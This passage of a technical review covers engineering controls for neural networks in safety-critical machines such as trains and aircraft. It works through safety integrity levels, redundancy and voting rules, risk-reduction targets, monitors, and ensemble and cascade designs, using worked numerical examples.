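# Design controls for neural-network safety: ensembles, self-monitoring and added layers, and what it costs to verify them

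## Neural-network components and how safety engineers count risk

Design controls for neural-network safety are engineering measures that limit the harm when a neural network inside a machine gives a wrong answer. Engineers use neural networks in cars, aircraft, trains and process plants for jobs that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. Better training reduces their mistakes but does not eliminate them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that perception systems built this way will never be perfect. Engineers therefore add controls around the network or inside it. Judging such a control requires some knowledge of what a network computes and how safety engineers count dangerous failures, a practice that developed around relays, valves and pressure sensors.

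### What a trained network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as scores for "stop sign" and "no stop sign". The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to the next layer. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero.

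A toy network for braking shows the whole procedure. Let s be the speed at which a vehicle closes on an obstacle and d the distance to it, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One layer of two units leads to the output:

- h₁ = ReLU(2s − d)
- h₂ = ReLU(d − s)
- brake = 0.4h₁ − 0.2h₂ + 0.2

For a fast approach at short range, say s = 0.8 and d = 0.4, the first unit outputs 1.2 and the second outputs 0 because its sum is negative. The brake command is then 0.68 of full force. A network for camera images works the same way but has millions of weights.

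In a real network, a training program sets those weights. In supervised learning, the program starts from arbitrary values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the gap between output and label with a loss function, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a working group drawn largely from aerospace, rail and car companies, gives three reasons why the result falls short of the ideal function. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent that function. The training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs. The training program may also stop at weights that are not the best even for that sample.

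Engineers can trace each line of conventional safety software back through the design to the requirement it serves. Nobody can do that with one trained weight among millions in a neural network. Delseny and colleagues observe that a network's behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions, and the National Academies therefore regard the data as the specification. That specification is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every laser scan. Safety therefore rests on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. A network can also fit its examples for the wrong reason. The National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

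Engineers can specify in advance the conditions in which a system is designed to run, called its operational design domain. For a driver-assistance system, these might be freeways in daylight and good weather. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a study of aircraft systems, treats the domain as the description of a network's possible inputs, which should include how often each input occurs. Even inside the domain, a network can receive an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike its training data, and may give any answer at all. For example, a kind of vehicle that appeared in no training image can turn up on a sunny freeway.

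### Random faults and systematic errors

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems on which many industries base their own, divides failures into two classes. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because a part has degraded. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, summarizes this as "your kit breaks". A systematic failure follows deterministically from a certain cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation removes it. For example, a corroded relay contact can cause a random hardware failure, while a wrong formula in a program can cause a systematic failure that will recur even if a technician replaces the computer with an identical one.

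This distinction determines which failures engineers have been willing to quantify. According to the standard's notes, they can predict random failure rates with reasonable accuracy, because large numbers of parts degrade at predictable rates, but they cannot do the same for systematic failures. Civil aviation applies the same distinction. As Pai describes the practice, hardware gets a numerical failure target, while software gets a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously it must be written and checked.

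A network's wrong answers are systematic. Once its weights are frozen, the network is a fixed function, so an image that draws a wrong answer today will draw the same wrong answer every time. (A fault in the computer that runs the network is another matter, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) leaves such faults to the existing standards.) Failures in service still look random, because the order in which the world supplies inputs is close to random. Pai accordingly defines a network's probability of failure as the combined frequency of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

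P(failure) = Σ wrong(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and wrong(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. With the same weights, it fails on about 0.3% of all images if 1% of them are foggy, and on about 2.1% if 10% are.

This step from systematic errors to a probability is contested. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects hardware failure-rate methods for machine learning altogether, because counting failures does little to expose the design flaws behind them and because the models behave non-deterministically. The first argument is the better one. A failure probability holds for only one mix of inputs and does not identify the cause, so engineers still have to look for the flaw. The second argument is weak for the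 networks at issue here. Delseny and colleagues also call learning algorithms stochastic, but chance enters mainly during training. Two training runs can produce different networks, but each network is a fixed function once frozen.

### Hazard rate, failure on demand and risk reduction

Three quantities recur in every safety argument about a control. The hazard rate is how often per hour a system produces a dangerous failure. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails when a situation requires it to act. The risk reduction factor is the rate of dangerous failures without a control divided by the rate with it. With invented figures for the first, and for the others a safety device whose job comes up once a year:

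- Hazard rate: 4 dangerous failures in 2,000,000 hours = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- Probability of failure on demand: 1 failure in 200 demands = 0.005.
- Risk reduction factor: 1 event per year ÷ 1 event per 200 years = 200.

In *Functional Safety*, a set of university course notes, Lundteigen (2026) calculates the rate of hazardous events as the rate of demands times the probability of failure on demand. The risk reduction factor is therefore 1 divided by that probability. This calculation assumes that the device has a role in every demand and causes no dangerous failures of its own.

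IEC 61508 sorts required dependability into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs). A safety function that acts less than once a year on average works in low-demand mode, and its band depends on its probability of failure on demand. A function that acts once a year or more, or runs continuously as part of normal operation, is banded by its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
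|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The upper limit of SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, is equivalent to one in more than 1,100 years of continuous operation. The National Academies give traffic lights as a plausible example of a SIL 1 system and fly-by-wire flight control as one of a SIL 4 system. Railway signalling relies on many SIL 4 functions, according to Lundteigen, while some other industries exclude the level as unrealistic. The standard's current edition is the second, from 2010, and the 61508 Association expects a third in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

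Besides a failure-rate band, each SIL sets requirements for hardware architecture, software, tools and working procedures. These get stricter at each level and are needed because a calculated failure probability leaves out some types of failure. A measured failure rate within the SIL 3 band is therefore not enough to make a component SIL 3. This evidence is especially inadequate for a neural network, because nearly all of its failures are systematic.

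### Redundancy, voting and fail-safe states

Engineers can obtain these reductions without AI. In Lundteigen's example, the outlet valve of a pressurised tank closes by mistake once a year, and the pressure rises. An electronic trip, which shuts off the inflow when a sensor reads high, has a risk reduction factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve has a factor of 10. Together they reduce dangerous overpressure from once a year to once in 100 × 10 = 1,000 years, provided that a fault in one device does not affect the other.

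Both devices drive the tank to a fail-safe state, in which the original fault can do no harm. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, repeats the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's point that thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst but make the explosion worse if it does, because the pressure is higher. A relief valve, by contrast, makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Similarly, a more accurate network still needs a device that acts when the network is wrong. A train can reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs a simpler controller or a prepared action to fall back on after an alarm.

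Redundancy means fitting more equipment than the task strictly needs, so that one failure does not defeat the function. If the tank has several pressure transmitters, a voting rule determines when to trip. Engineers write "2oo3" for a rule under which two out of three transmitters must read high. Assume, for illustration, that each transmitter misses a real overpressure 1 time in 100, gives a false high reading 1 time in 100, and fails independently of the others:

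| Rule | Trips when | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | the only transmitter reads high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | either of two reads high | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 2oo2 | both of two read high | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | any two of three read high | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The 1oo2 rule is best at preventing missed trips but causes more needless shutdowns, while 2oo3 does well on both but needs a third transmitter. The benefits are smaller in real calculations, which include common-cause failures that disable the transmitters together and that voting cannot remove. The 61508 Association's *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) includes extra terms for these failures in its formulas for 1oo2 and 2oo3.

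Voting among identical units protects against random hardware faults. If engineers install the same frozen network on three computers with a 2oo3 vote, the vote masks a broken memory chip in one computer. But when the network gets an image wrong, all three copies return the same wrong answer, so the vote does not catch the error. Redundancy helps against systematic errors only to the extent that the redundant parts err on different inputs.

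### Three families of control

An ensemble is two or more trained networks that do the same task and whose outputs the system combines, such as three separately trained sign detectors under a 2oo3 vote. A self-monitor checks a network using that network's inputs, internal values or outputs. An independent checker is a separate component, usually simpler and with its own sensors, that can override the network. The National Academies describe a monitor that uses satellite position, ambient light and signs of fog to prevent a freeway driving system from operating outside its design domain. If any part of this monitor relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. An added layer bounds, corrects or withholds the network's output. In Pai's worked example, a network on a taxiing aircraft detects No Entry signs in camera images, and a stage after the network confirms a sign only when at least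 6 of 12 images contain a detection.

The sign detector also shows how much can hang on one assumption. The safety assessment tolerates a failure to confirm a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. Let the network miss the sign in 10% of single images, and let the misses be independent. Confirmation fails when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses:

Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

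where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. A miss rate of 1 in 10 becomes 1 in 20,000, an apparent reduction by a factor of 2,000, and the target still holds up to a single-image miss rate of about 12.4%. But twelve images of one sign, through one camera and in one light, resemble each other closely, and a systematic error on the first is likely to recur on the second. If all twelve images always shared the same fate, the stage would gain nothing and the aircraft would miss 1 sign in 10. So the reduction expected under independence needs to stay apart from the reduction that engineers measure on the real system, and both from the credit, which is the reduction that an assessor accepts in a safety argument.

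### Testing and formal verification

Testing a component on a sample of inputs gives an estimate of how often it will fail in service. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to choose the sample size. For n independent images, the chance that the measured miss rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Limiting that chance to 1 in 1,000 for ε = 0.012 takes 26,393 images. The images must be independent and representative of service, which is harder to achieve than collecting that many.

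Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The toy braking network is small enough to verify by hand. If s and d are each between 0 and 1, then 2s − d is between −1 and 2, so h₁ is between 0 and 2. Likewise, d − s is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1. The brake command therefore never falls below 0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0 and never exceeds 0.8 − 0 + 0.2 = 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing, but it doesn't show whether 0.68 is enough braking for a fast approach at short range.

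Correctness is hard to prove for image networks, first because nobody has a formula for "there is a car in this image". Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that every image within a small distance of a given image x gets the same answer as x. If the answer for x is wrong, it is then wrong for all those nearby images too. *Safety* reports that checking one input often takes as much computation as several thousand runs of the network. The National Academies find that the methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing for those. Small added stages are far easier to verify. The 6-of-12 rule, for example, can receive only 4,096 patterns of hits and misses, and a computer can check every one.

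## Setting the risk-reduction target and choosing a control

A risk-reduction target comes from three numbers: how often a situation requires the network to act, the probability that the network misses it, and the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures that the safety argument allows.

required factor = (rate of demanding situations × miss probability) ÷ tolerable hazard rate

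Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, study a camera-based detector for driverless freight trains, and their figures make a convenient example. They assume that an obstacle, or a condition such as dense fog that spoils the images, turns up twice in 24 hours. A single detection channel misses 4% of obstacles, and the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Applying the 4% to both daily events gives:

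- Demand rate: 2 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.083 per hour.
- Misses without a control: 0.083 × 0.04 ≈ 0.0033 per hour, or one every 12 or 13 days.
- Required factor: 0.0033 ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 33,000.

A control therefore has to stop all but 1 in 33,000 misses from causing harm. Engineers also express this as coverage, the share of the network's dangerous failures that a control detects and prevents from causing harm. Here the required coverage is 99.997%. A monitor with 99% coverage would reduce harmful misses by a factor of only 100.

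A risk-reduction factor of 33,000 falls in the SIL 4 band for low-demand controls, but this control would be needed about 29 times a year, too often to count as low-demand. The SIL therefore depends on the hourly failure rate, and 10⁻⁷ per hour corresponds to SIL 3.

### Where the inputs come from

Gleirscher and colleagues take the tolerable rate from SIL 3 because a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger-train collision. The European rail standards of the time had no figure for driverless trains. A tolerable rate may also have to cover several hazards. In the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), developers give each hazard a provisional share of the total acceptable risk and may adjust the shares as the design matures. If missed obstacles were allotted only half of the 10⁻⁷, the required factor would double to about 67,000.

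Another possible benchmark is the driver whom the system replaces. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) collects the distances at which people detect objects on the track, which range from 147 to 600 m for an adult-sized target and from 106 to 320 m for a child-sized one. Detection distance affects what counts as a miss, because a detection that comes too late for braking is no better than none. A train that slows at 0.5 m/s² (an assumed value) needs about 1,100 m to stop from 120 km/h but about 120 m from 40 km/h. The same detector can therefore have very different miss probabilities at different speeds.

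The miss probability is the weakest of the three inputs. Gleirscher and colleagues consider values from 2% to 10%, which would require a factor of 17,000 to 83,000. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives 80–99% as the typical target accuracy for AI models and concludes that this falls short of SIL hazard rates. The conclusion is right for obstacle detection, but accuracy has no unit of time, so comparing it with a hazard rate requires a demand rate. With a 1% miss probability and a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, one demand an hour requires a factor of 100,000, while one demand a year requires about 11.

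CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, goes further and states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That is too strong for a frozen network facing a known mix of inputs, but the mix in service is rarely known well. A cautious designer can give the network no credit by setting its miss probability to 1, which raises the train's required risk-reduction factor to about 830,000. Good evidence about the network can reduce this requirement by at most a factor of 25, and the control has to supply the rest.

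### The hierarchy of controls

People use the word "guardrail" for almost any safeguard on an AI system. In its announcement *New white paper* (2024), the University of York asks whether the idea is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific strategies. Safety engineers traditionally rank their options in a hierarchy of controls. They first try to eliminate the hazard, then to substitute something less hazardous, then to add engineering controls, then administrative controls such as procedures and training, and finally protective equipment.

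For the train, elimination means keeping obstacles off the track. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that driverless metros have run for decades behind platform screen doors and on secured tracks, where designers can neglect unexpected obstacles. Keeping out only some obstacles still lowers the target. If fencing cut demands from two a day to one every 30 days, the required factor would fall from 33,000 to about 560.

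Substitution could mean a lower speed or a simpler technology in place of the network. Ensembles, monitors, checkers and added layers are all engineering controls. A person who watches the system is an administrative control, and an unreliable one, because people may stop checking a system that usually works well, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn. Protective equipment does little for someone hit by a train. The ranking makes particular sense for neural networks because a fence works even when the network fails in a way nobody foresaw.

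Engineering controls can be intrinsic (part of the network) or extrinsic (outside it). A network trained to withhold an answer when unsure has an intrinsic control, while a separate program that caps the network's speed command is extrinsic. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides monitors into internal and external. Changing an internal monitor requires retraining the whole model, whereas a separate safety team can develop an external one later.

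An extrinsic control is not necessarily independent of the network. The survey counts a separate program that reads the network's hidden layers as extrinsic, but that program's only information about the track comes from the network's camera. Both will therefore miss an obstacle that isn't visible in the image.

### Adelard's monitors and risk tables

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, starts with the safety claim a control is meant to support. A designer can argue that the wider system tolerates the AI's failures, that other components prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes greater risks than it creates. The first argument is plausible when an AI tunes a setting within a range where every value is safe. Adelard adds that this alone cannot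 justify using AI, since a random number generator confined to that range would be just as safe. The regulators' joint paper gives an example of the third argument, in which a robot takes over work in a glove box. The robot might damage the containment, but it spares the operators a radiation dose.

For the claim that other components prevent harm, Adelard distinguishes three classes of monitor:

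- An environment monitor checks that the inputs and surroundings are within the range for which engineers designed the system. On the train, it could measure whether there is enough light for the camera.
- A health monitor looks at the AI's internal state for signs of uncertainty, such as a low confidence value.
- A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against bounds that engineers know to be safe, such as a maximum speed.

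Adelard has doubts about relying heavily on detectors of out-of-distribution inputs or on confidence values. One device can also belong to two classes. A geofence, for example, confines a vehicle to certain locations, which both keeps it inside its design domain and limits its behaviour. The bounds have to leave room for useful work, since a train that brakes at every shadow may be safe but isn't useful. Adelard therefore recommends that normal operation lie inside both a safe region and an effective one.

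The companion report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), grades the risk of deployment by the consequences of a failure and by how easily monitors or people can detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A second table grades risk by autonomy: low for systems that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control and high for fully autonomous ones. The grades are relative, and Adelard leaves failure frequency out of the table above because it may be hard to determine for AI. The tables therefore cannot replace the target calculation and are more useful for identifying where a control will need the most scrutiny.

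A missed obstacle on the railway belongs in the "High" cell. The network outputs "no obstacle", which is the correct output nearly all the time, so nothing about it looks wrong. Adelard calls such failures "plausible but wrong". A monitor that made them detectable would lower the grade only to medium, because the consequences would stay the same.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also consider whether there is time to check the AI's output. Engineers can check an AI-written maintenance plan before anyone acts on it, but nobody can check each of a train's detections while it is moving at speed. When there is no time to check, either the AI has to work or more robust components have to compensate for its failures.

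### Which controls catch which failures

The failures in the table below have different causes, and a control that works against one can be useless against another. A bit flip, a hardware fault in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, can change a weight drastically.

| Failure | Controls that can catch it | Controls that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution input | Environment monitor, for some kinds of input; independent checker with a different type of sensor | Identical copies with a vote; output limits, if the wrong answer lies within them |
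| Confident error on an ordinary input | Independent checker; ensemble, if its members err on different inputs | Environment monitor; confidence threshold; identical copies with a vote |
| Output outside physical limits | Output limiter or other behaviour monitor | Environment monitor, if the input is ordinary; identical copies with a vote |
| Hardware bit flip | Identical copies on separate computers with a vote; output limiter, if the flip pushes the output out of range | Environment monitor; several networks on one computer, if the flip hits a part they share |
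| Sensor fault | Signal checks on the input; backup sensor | Identical copies fed by the same sensor; output limits, if the wrong answer lies within them |

Ferreira and colleagues find that simple image statistics work well for out-of-distribution inputs caused by sensor defects, lighting or weather, but not for those caused by unfamiliar objects in a clear picture. In one of their examples, a dog crosses the road, but the network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with no category for dogs, so it has no correct label for it. In another, a detector trained on pedestrians in summer clothes is used on people dressed for winter. A second camera would not help in either case, since it would deliver the same unfamiliar picture. A laser that measures only whether something is in the way might help, because it doesn't need to recognise the object.

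Confident errors on ordinary inputs are harder to catch, because an environment monitor finds nothing unusual to flag and the confidence value is high by definition. Ferreira and colleagues argue that designers should judge monitors by how well they detect wrong answers, because an input's familiarity is not a reliable sign that it is safe. A monitor can be good at recognising unfamiliar images and still miss most of the errors that matter.

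Of the faults in the table, identical copies help only against bit flips. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the rail standard EN 50129 likewise accepts redundancy as a fail-safe measure only against random hardware faults. A designer who duplicates a network to guard against its wrong answers therefore cannot claim credit for this under that standard alone.

### Latency, computing power and false alarms

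A control that can catch a failure in principle may still be too slow. At 120 km/h a train covers 33 m every second. If a rule needs 12 images and they arrive at 10 per second, the train travels 40 m before the rule has all of them. Monte Carlo dropout, a popular way to estimate uncertainty, runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the answers vary. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, 20 runs in sequence take 0.6 seconds, or another 20 m. More processors can shorten the delay, but they add cost, heat and weight. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates need too much computation for real-time use, and that the cheaper approximations are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

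False alarms rule out more controls than one might expect, because dangerous misses are rare and checks are frequent. Suppose a monitor examines 10 images per second and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000. It would raise about 86 false alarms a day. The train's network misses an obstacle only about once every 12 days, so there would be more than 1,000 false alarms for each real miss. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but add delay.

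These alarms can also create danger. In a nuclear plant, unnecessary turbine trips can lead to reactor trips, which put extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) tests a neural network that detects railway stop signals. The researchers added a safety shield, which accepted detections only at known signal positions, and a certificate checker, which had to confirm each detection. They ran 500 simulations of each combination. Both controls removed false stop signals, but the two together did worse than the shield alone, partly because the checker rejected some correct detections. If a control can discard a true warning, its own dangerous failures count against the risk reduction.

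### Whether a safe state exists

An alarm reduces risk only if something safe can follow it, so the reliability of the fallback limits the whole control. If the control causes no dangerous failures of its own:

risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ (1 − coverage × probability that the fallback succeeds)

With 99% coverage and a fallback that always works, the risk-reduction factor is 100. If the fallback works 9 times out of 10, the factor drops to about 9, and even perfect detection could not raise it above 10.

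A safe state such as a standstill makes a reliable fallback much easier to build. It also widens the choice of controls, since the monitor only has to detect that something may be wrong, not work out the right answer. Adelard's route map suggests that an AI whose errors are difficult to monitor may still be tolerable if a safe state exists. In its example, a simpler decision tree or set of rules cross-checks a deep network's decisions for safety.

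When a system has no safe state, the fallback has to carry on with the task. Adelard considers it unlikely that a conventional system could do this, because if one could, engineers would have used it in the first place. Control usually passes to a person, who needs enough time and attention to take over. For an aircraft in flight, a designer may have to reject a good monitor because nothing dependable can act on its alarms.

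The freight train can already brake, so the remaining problem is detecting obstacles. Limiting the outputs doesn't help, because "no obstacle" is a normal output, and identical copies would miss the same obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore choose channels that work differently, and their design stops the train when its detection modules disagree. In theory, this meets the target if the channels fail independently.

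## Building an ensemble and combining its outputs

An ensemble helps only where its members err on different inputs, so engineers first decide what should differ between them. They then train the members, run them all on labelled examples not used in training, and use the results to choose a rule for combining the outputs into one. The final test needs new examples, because a rule tuned on one set will perform better on that set than it does in general.

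### Making the members different

The easiest way to make the networks in an ensemble differ is to rely on chance. In a deep ensemble, several networks share an architecture and a training set, but each starts from different random weights, and the system averages their outputs. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy rose from 94.1% for one network to 95.2% for the ensemble, which removes about a fifth of the errors. On heavily corrupted versions of the photographs, it rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%. Random differences help even less when engineers fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained network, because the copies tend to settle on similar solutions, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025).

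Training an ensemble's networks on different data can help a little or a lot, depending on where the data come from. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into halves and trained the same type of network on each. Together the two networks classified 99.57% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all the images.

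Training on separately collected data does much more to make networks err on different inputs. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers by how often exactly one of a pair was right. New random starting weights made the least difference, followed in increasing order by training settings, architecture, training objective and dataset. Combining a base network that was 76.5% accurate with a 75.5% accurate network trained on other data raised accuracy to 83.4%. The second network also had a different training objective, so the gain cannot be attributed to the data alone. Collecting a second dataset from scratch may also cost more than the rest of the ensemble.

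Ensemble members with different architectures and training data can still fail together if they rely on the same camera and its image is unusable. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, therefore distinguish function-level diversity, in which members use different kinds of input, from design-level diversity, in which they differ in model, training data and development team. Design-level diversity is the idea behind N-version machine learning, named after N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. Adding a laser scanner to a camera provides function-level diversity, while adding a second camera provides little because fog affects both cameras.

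A channel without machine learning should differ most from the others. A radar that raises an alarm whenever an echo exceeds a fixed strength cannot fail because of gaps in training data, although heavy snow might still cause it and the camera to fail at the same time.

### Averages, votes and single alarms

Averaging uses each member's confidence as well as its answer. Suppose an alarm requires a score above 0.5, and three detectors give a scene scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45. The average is 0.60, so the system raises an alarm, whereas a majority vote would not. With scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.05, a majority vote raises an alarm, but the average of 0.40 does not. Averaging therefore reduces errors caused by members whose scores are near the threshold, but increases those caused by one member that is confidently wrong. It also requires scores that mean the same thing in every network, and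 Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to recalibrate all their models to get the best results.

The effect of a vote is easier to calculate. Take three detectors that each miss 4% of obstacles and raise a false alarm in 2% of clear scenes, and assume that they err independently. Under two-of-three voting, the system misses an obstacle when at least two detectors miss it:

- Misses: 3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³ ≈ 0.0047
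- False alarms: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

If any single alarm counts, the system misses an obstacle only when all three detectors do, but one mistaken detector is enough for a false alarm:

- Misses: 0.04³ = 0.000064
- False alarms: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False alarms in clear scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 4% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.47% | 0.12% |
| Any single alarm | 0.0064% | 5.9% |
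| All three must agree | 11.5% | 0.0008% |

As with the pressure transmitters, two-of-three voting lowers both errors, while the any-alarm rule cuts misses further but increases false alarms. Two-of-three voting reduces risk by a factor of 8.6, and the any-alarm rule reduces it by a factor of 625. The freight train needed a factor of about 33,000, which would take five such detectors under the any-alarm rule and produce false alarms in nearly 10% of clear scenes.

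All of this depends on the networks making errors independently. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that wrong outputs from three or more redundant networks might count as a "safe fault" under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The standard requires no measures against three or more independent hardware faults at once. Their suggestion applies this hardware rule to systematic errors, and it fails if the networks tend to be wrong on the same images, a possibility the next section examines.

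Measured gains from voting are much smaller than the table suggests. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks with different architectures and tested them on 6,315 images of German road signs. They also counted severe errors, those that could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

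| System | Correct | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 98.13% | 17 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 |
| Average | 98.32% | 14 |
| Average weighted by risk | 98.40% | 11 |

The majority vote did worse than the best member alone, partly because the system used the weakest network's answer when all three disagreed. The weighted average gave more influence to networks with fewer and milder errors. It reduced severe errors by a factor of about 1.5, but the counts were small enough for chance to matter. Weights can also defeat the purpose of an ensemble. The best network received 57% of the total weight, so it would win every weighted vote on labels alone.

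### Cascades and rejection

A cascade runs its members one at a time. If the first network's confidence reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer and stops. Otherwise it runs the second network, averages the two outputs and checks again. In *Wisdom of Committees* (Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues, 2020), a cascade matched the accuracy of a large image classifier with 5.4 times less computation on average.

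A cascade takes less computation than running every member, but it catches fewer confident errors, because it stops when the first network's confidence is high, even if the answer is wrong. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) instead runs a small ensemble and passes the input to a larger model when the members disagree, so at least two networks process every input. The average saving matters less in a vehicle than in a data centre, because a run of difficult images can require every member and the computer must still finish in time.

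An ensemble can also give no answer when its members disagree. In an early and deliberately naive experiment, Doran and Reif applied the two-out-of-two rule from conventional safety engineering to pairs of small networks reading MNIST digits. The system accepted a digit if both networks gave it and otherwise returned "undecided". One pair consisted of two similar networks that misread 0.42% and 0.39% of 10,000 test digits. They agreed on a wrong digit in 0.24% of cases and disagreed in 0.30%. (Independent errors would have produced wrong agreements in less than 0.002%.) Pairing the first network with a simpler type, which misread 1.60%, reduced wrong agreements to 0.19% but left 1.58% undecided. Rejecting disagreements thus reduces wrong answers but leaves more cases undecided. When Doran and Reif instead added the outputs of the two similar networks, the pair read 99.63% of digits correctly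 and left none undecided, but the better network alone had already read 99.61% correctly.

Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, combined a cascade with rejection at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. Each of their three small classifiers has a gate, a second network that estimates whether the classifier will be right about the image. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, set above 0.9, the system uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise the image goes to the next classifier, which learned from the images that earlier gates had turned down. After the third gate, the system rejects whatever remains and hands control to a safety measure such as reducing speed. The test used 12,630 images of German road signs:

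| System | Correct | Wrong | Rejected or passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 7,892 | 4,738 | 0 |
| First classifier with its gate | 6,658 | 700 | 5,272 |
| Full cascade | 8,094 | 1,003 | 3,533 |

The full cascade reduced wrong answers from 37.5% to 7.9% and rejected 28.0% of the images. Nearly all of the safety benefit came from the first gate. The other two classifiers made the system answer more often, adding 1,436 correct answers and 303 wrong ones. When forced to answer every time, the cascade was right on only 67.3% of images, compared with 62.5% for the first classifier alone.

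The classifiers were also very weak. The best single network in the experiment by Gao and colleagues misread fewer than 2% of signs from the same collection without rejecting any. The Barcelona design can use stronger classifiers, but its 4.7-fold error reduction may not carry over to them, since a good network's remaining errors could be harder for a gate to detect.

### Voting on detected objects

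A classifier gives one label per image, so the votes of several classifiers can be counted directly. An object detector gives a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Alpizar Santana (2022) notes in *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* that each detector predicts a different set of objects in different places. The software therefore has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before it counts votes.

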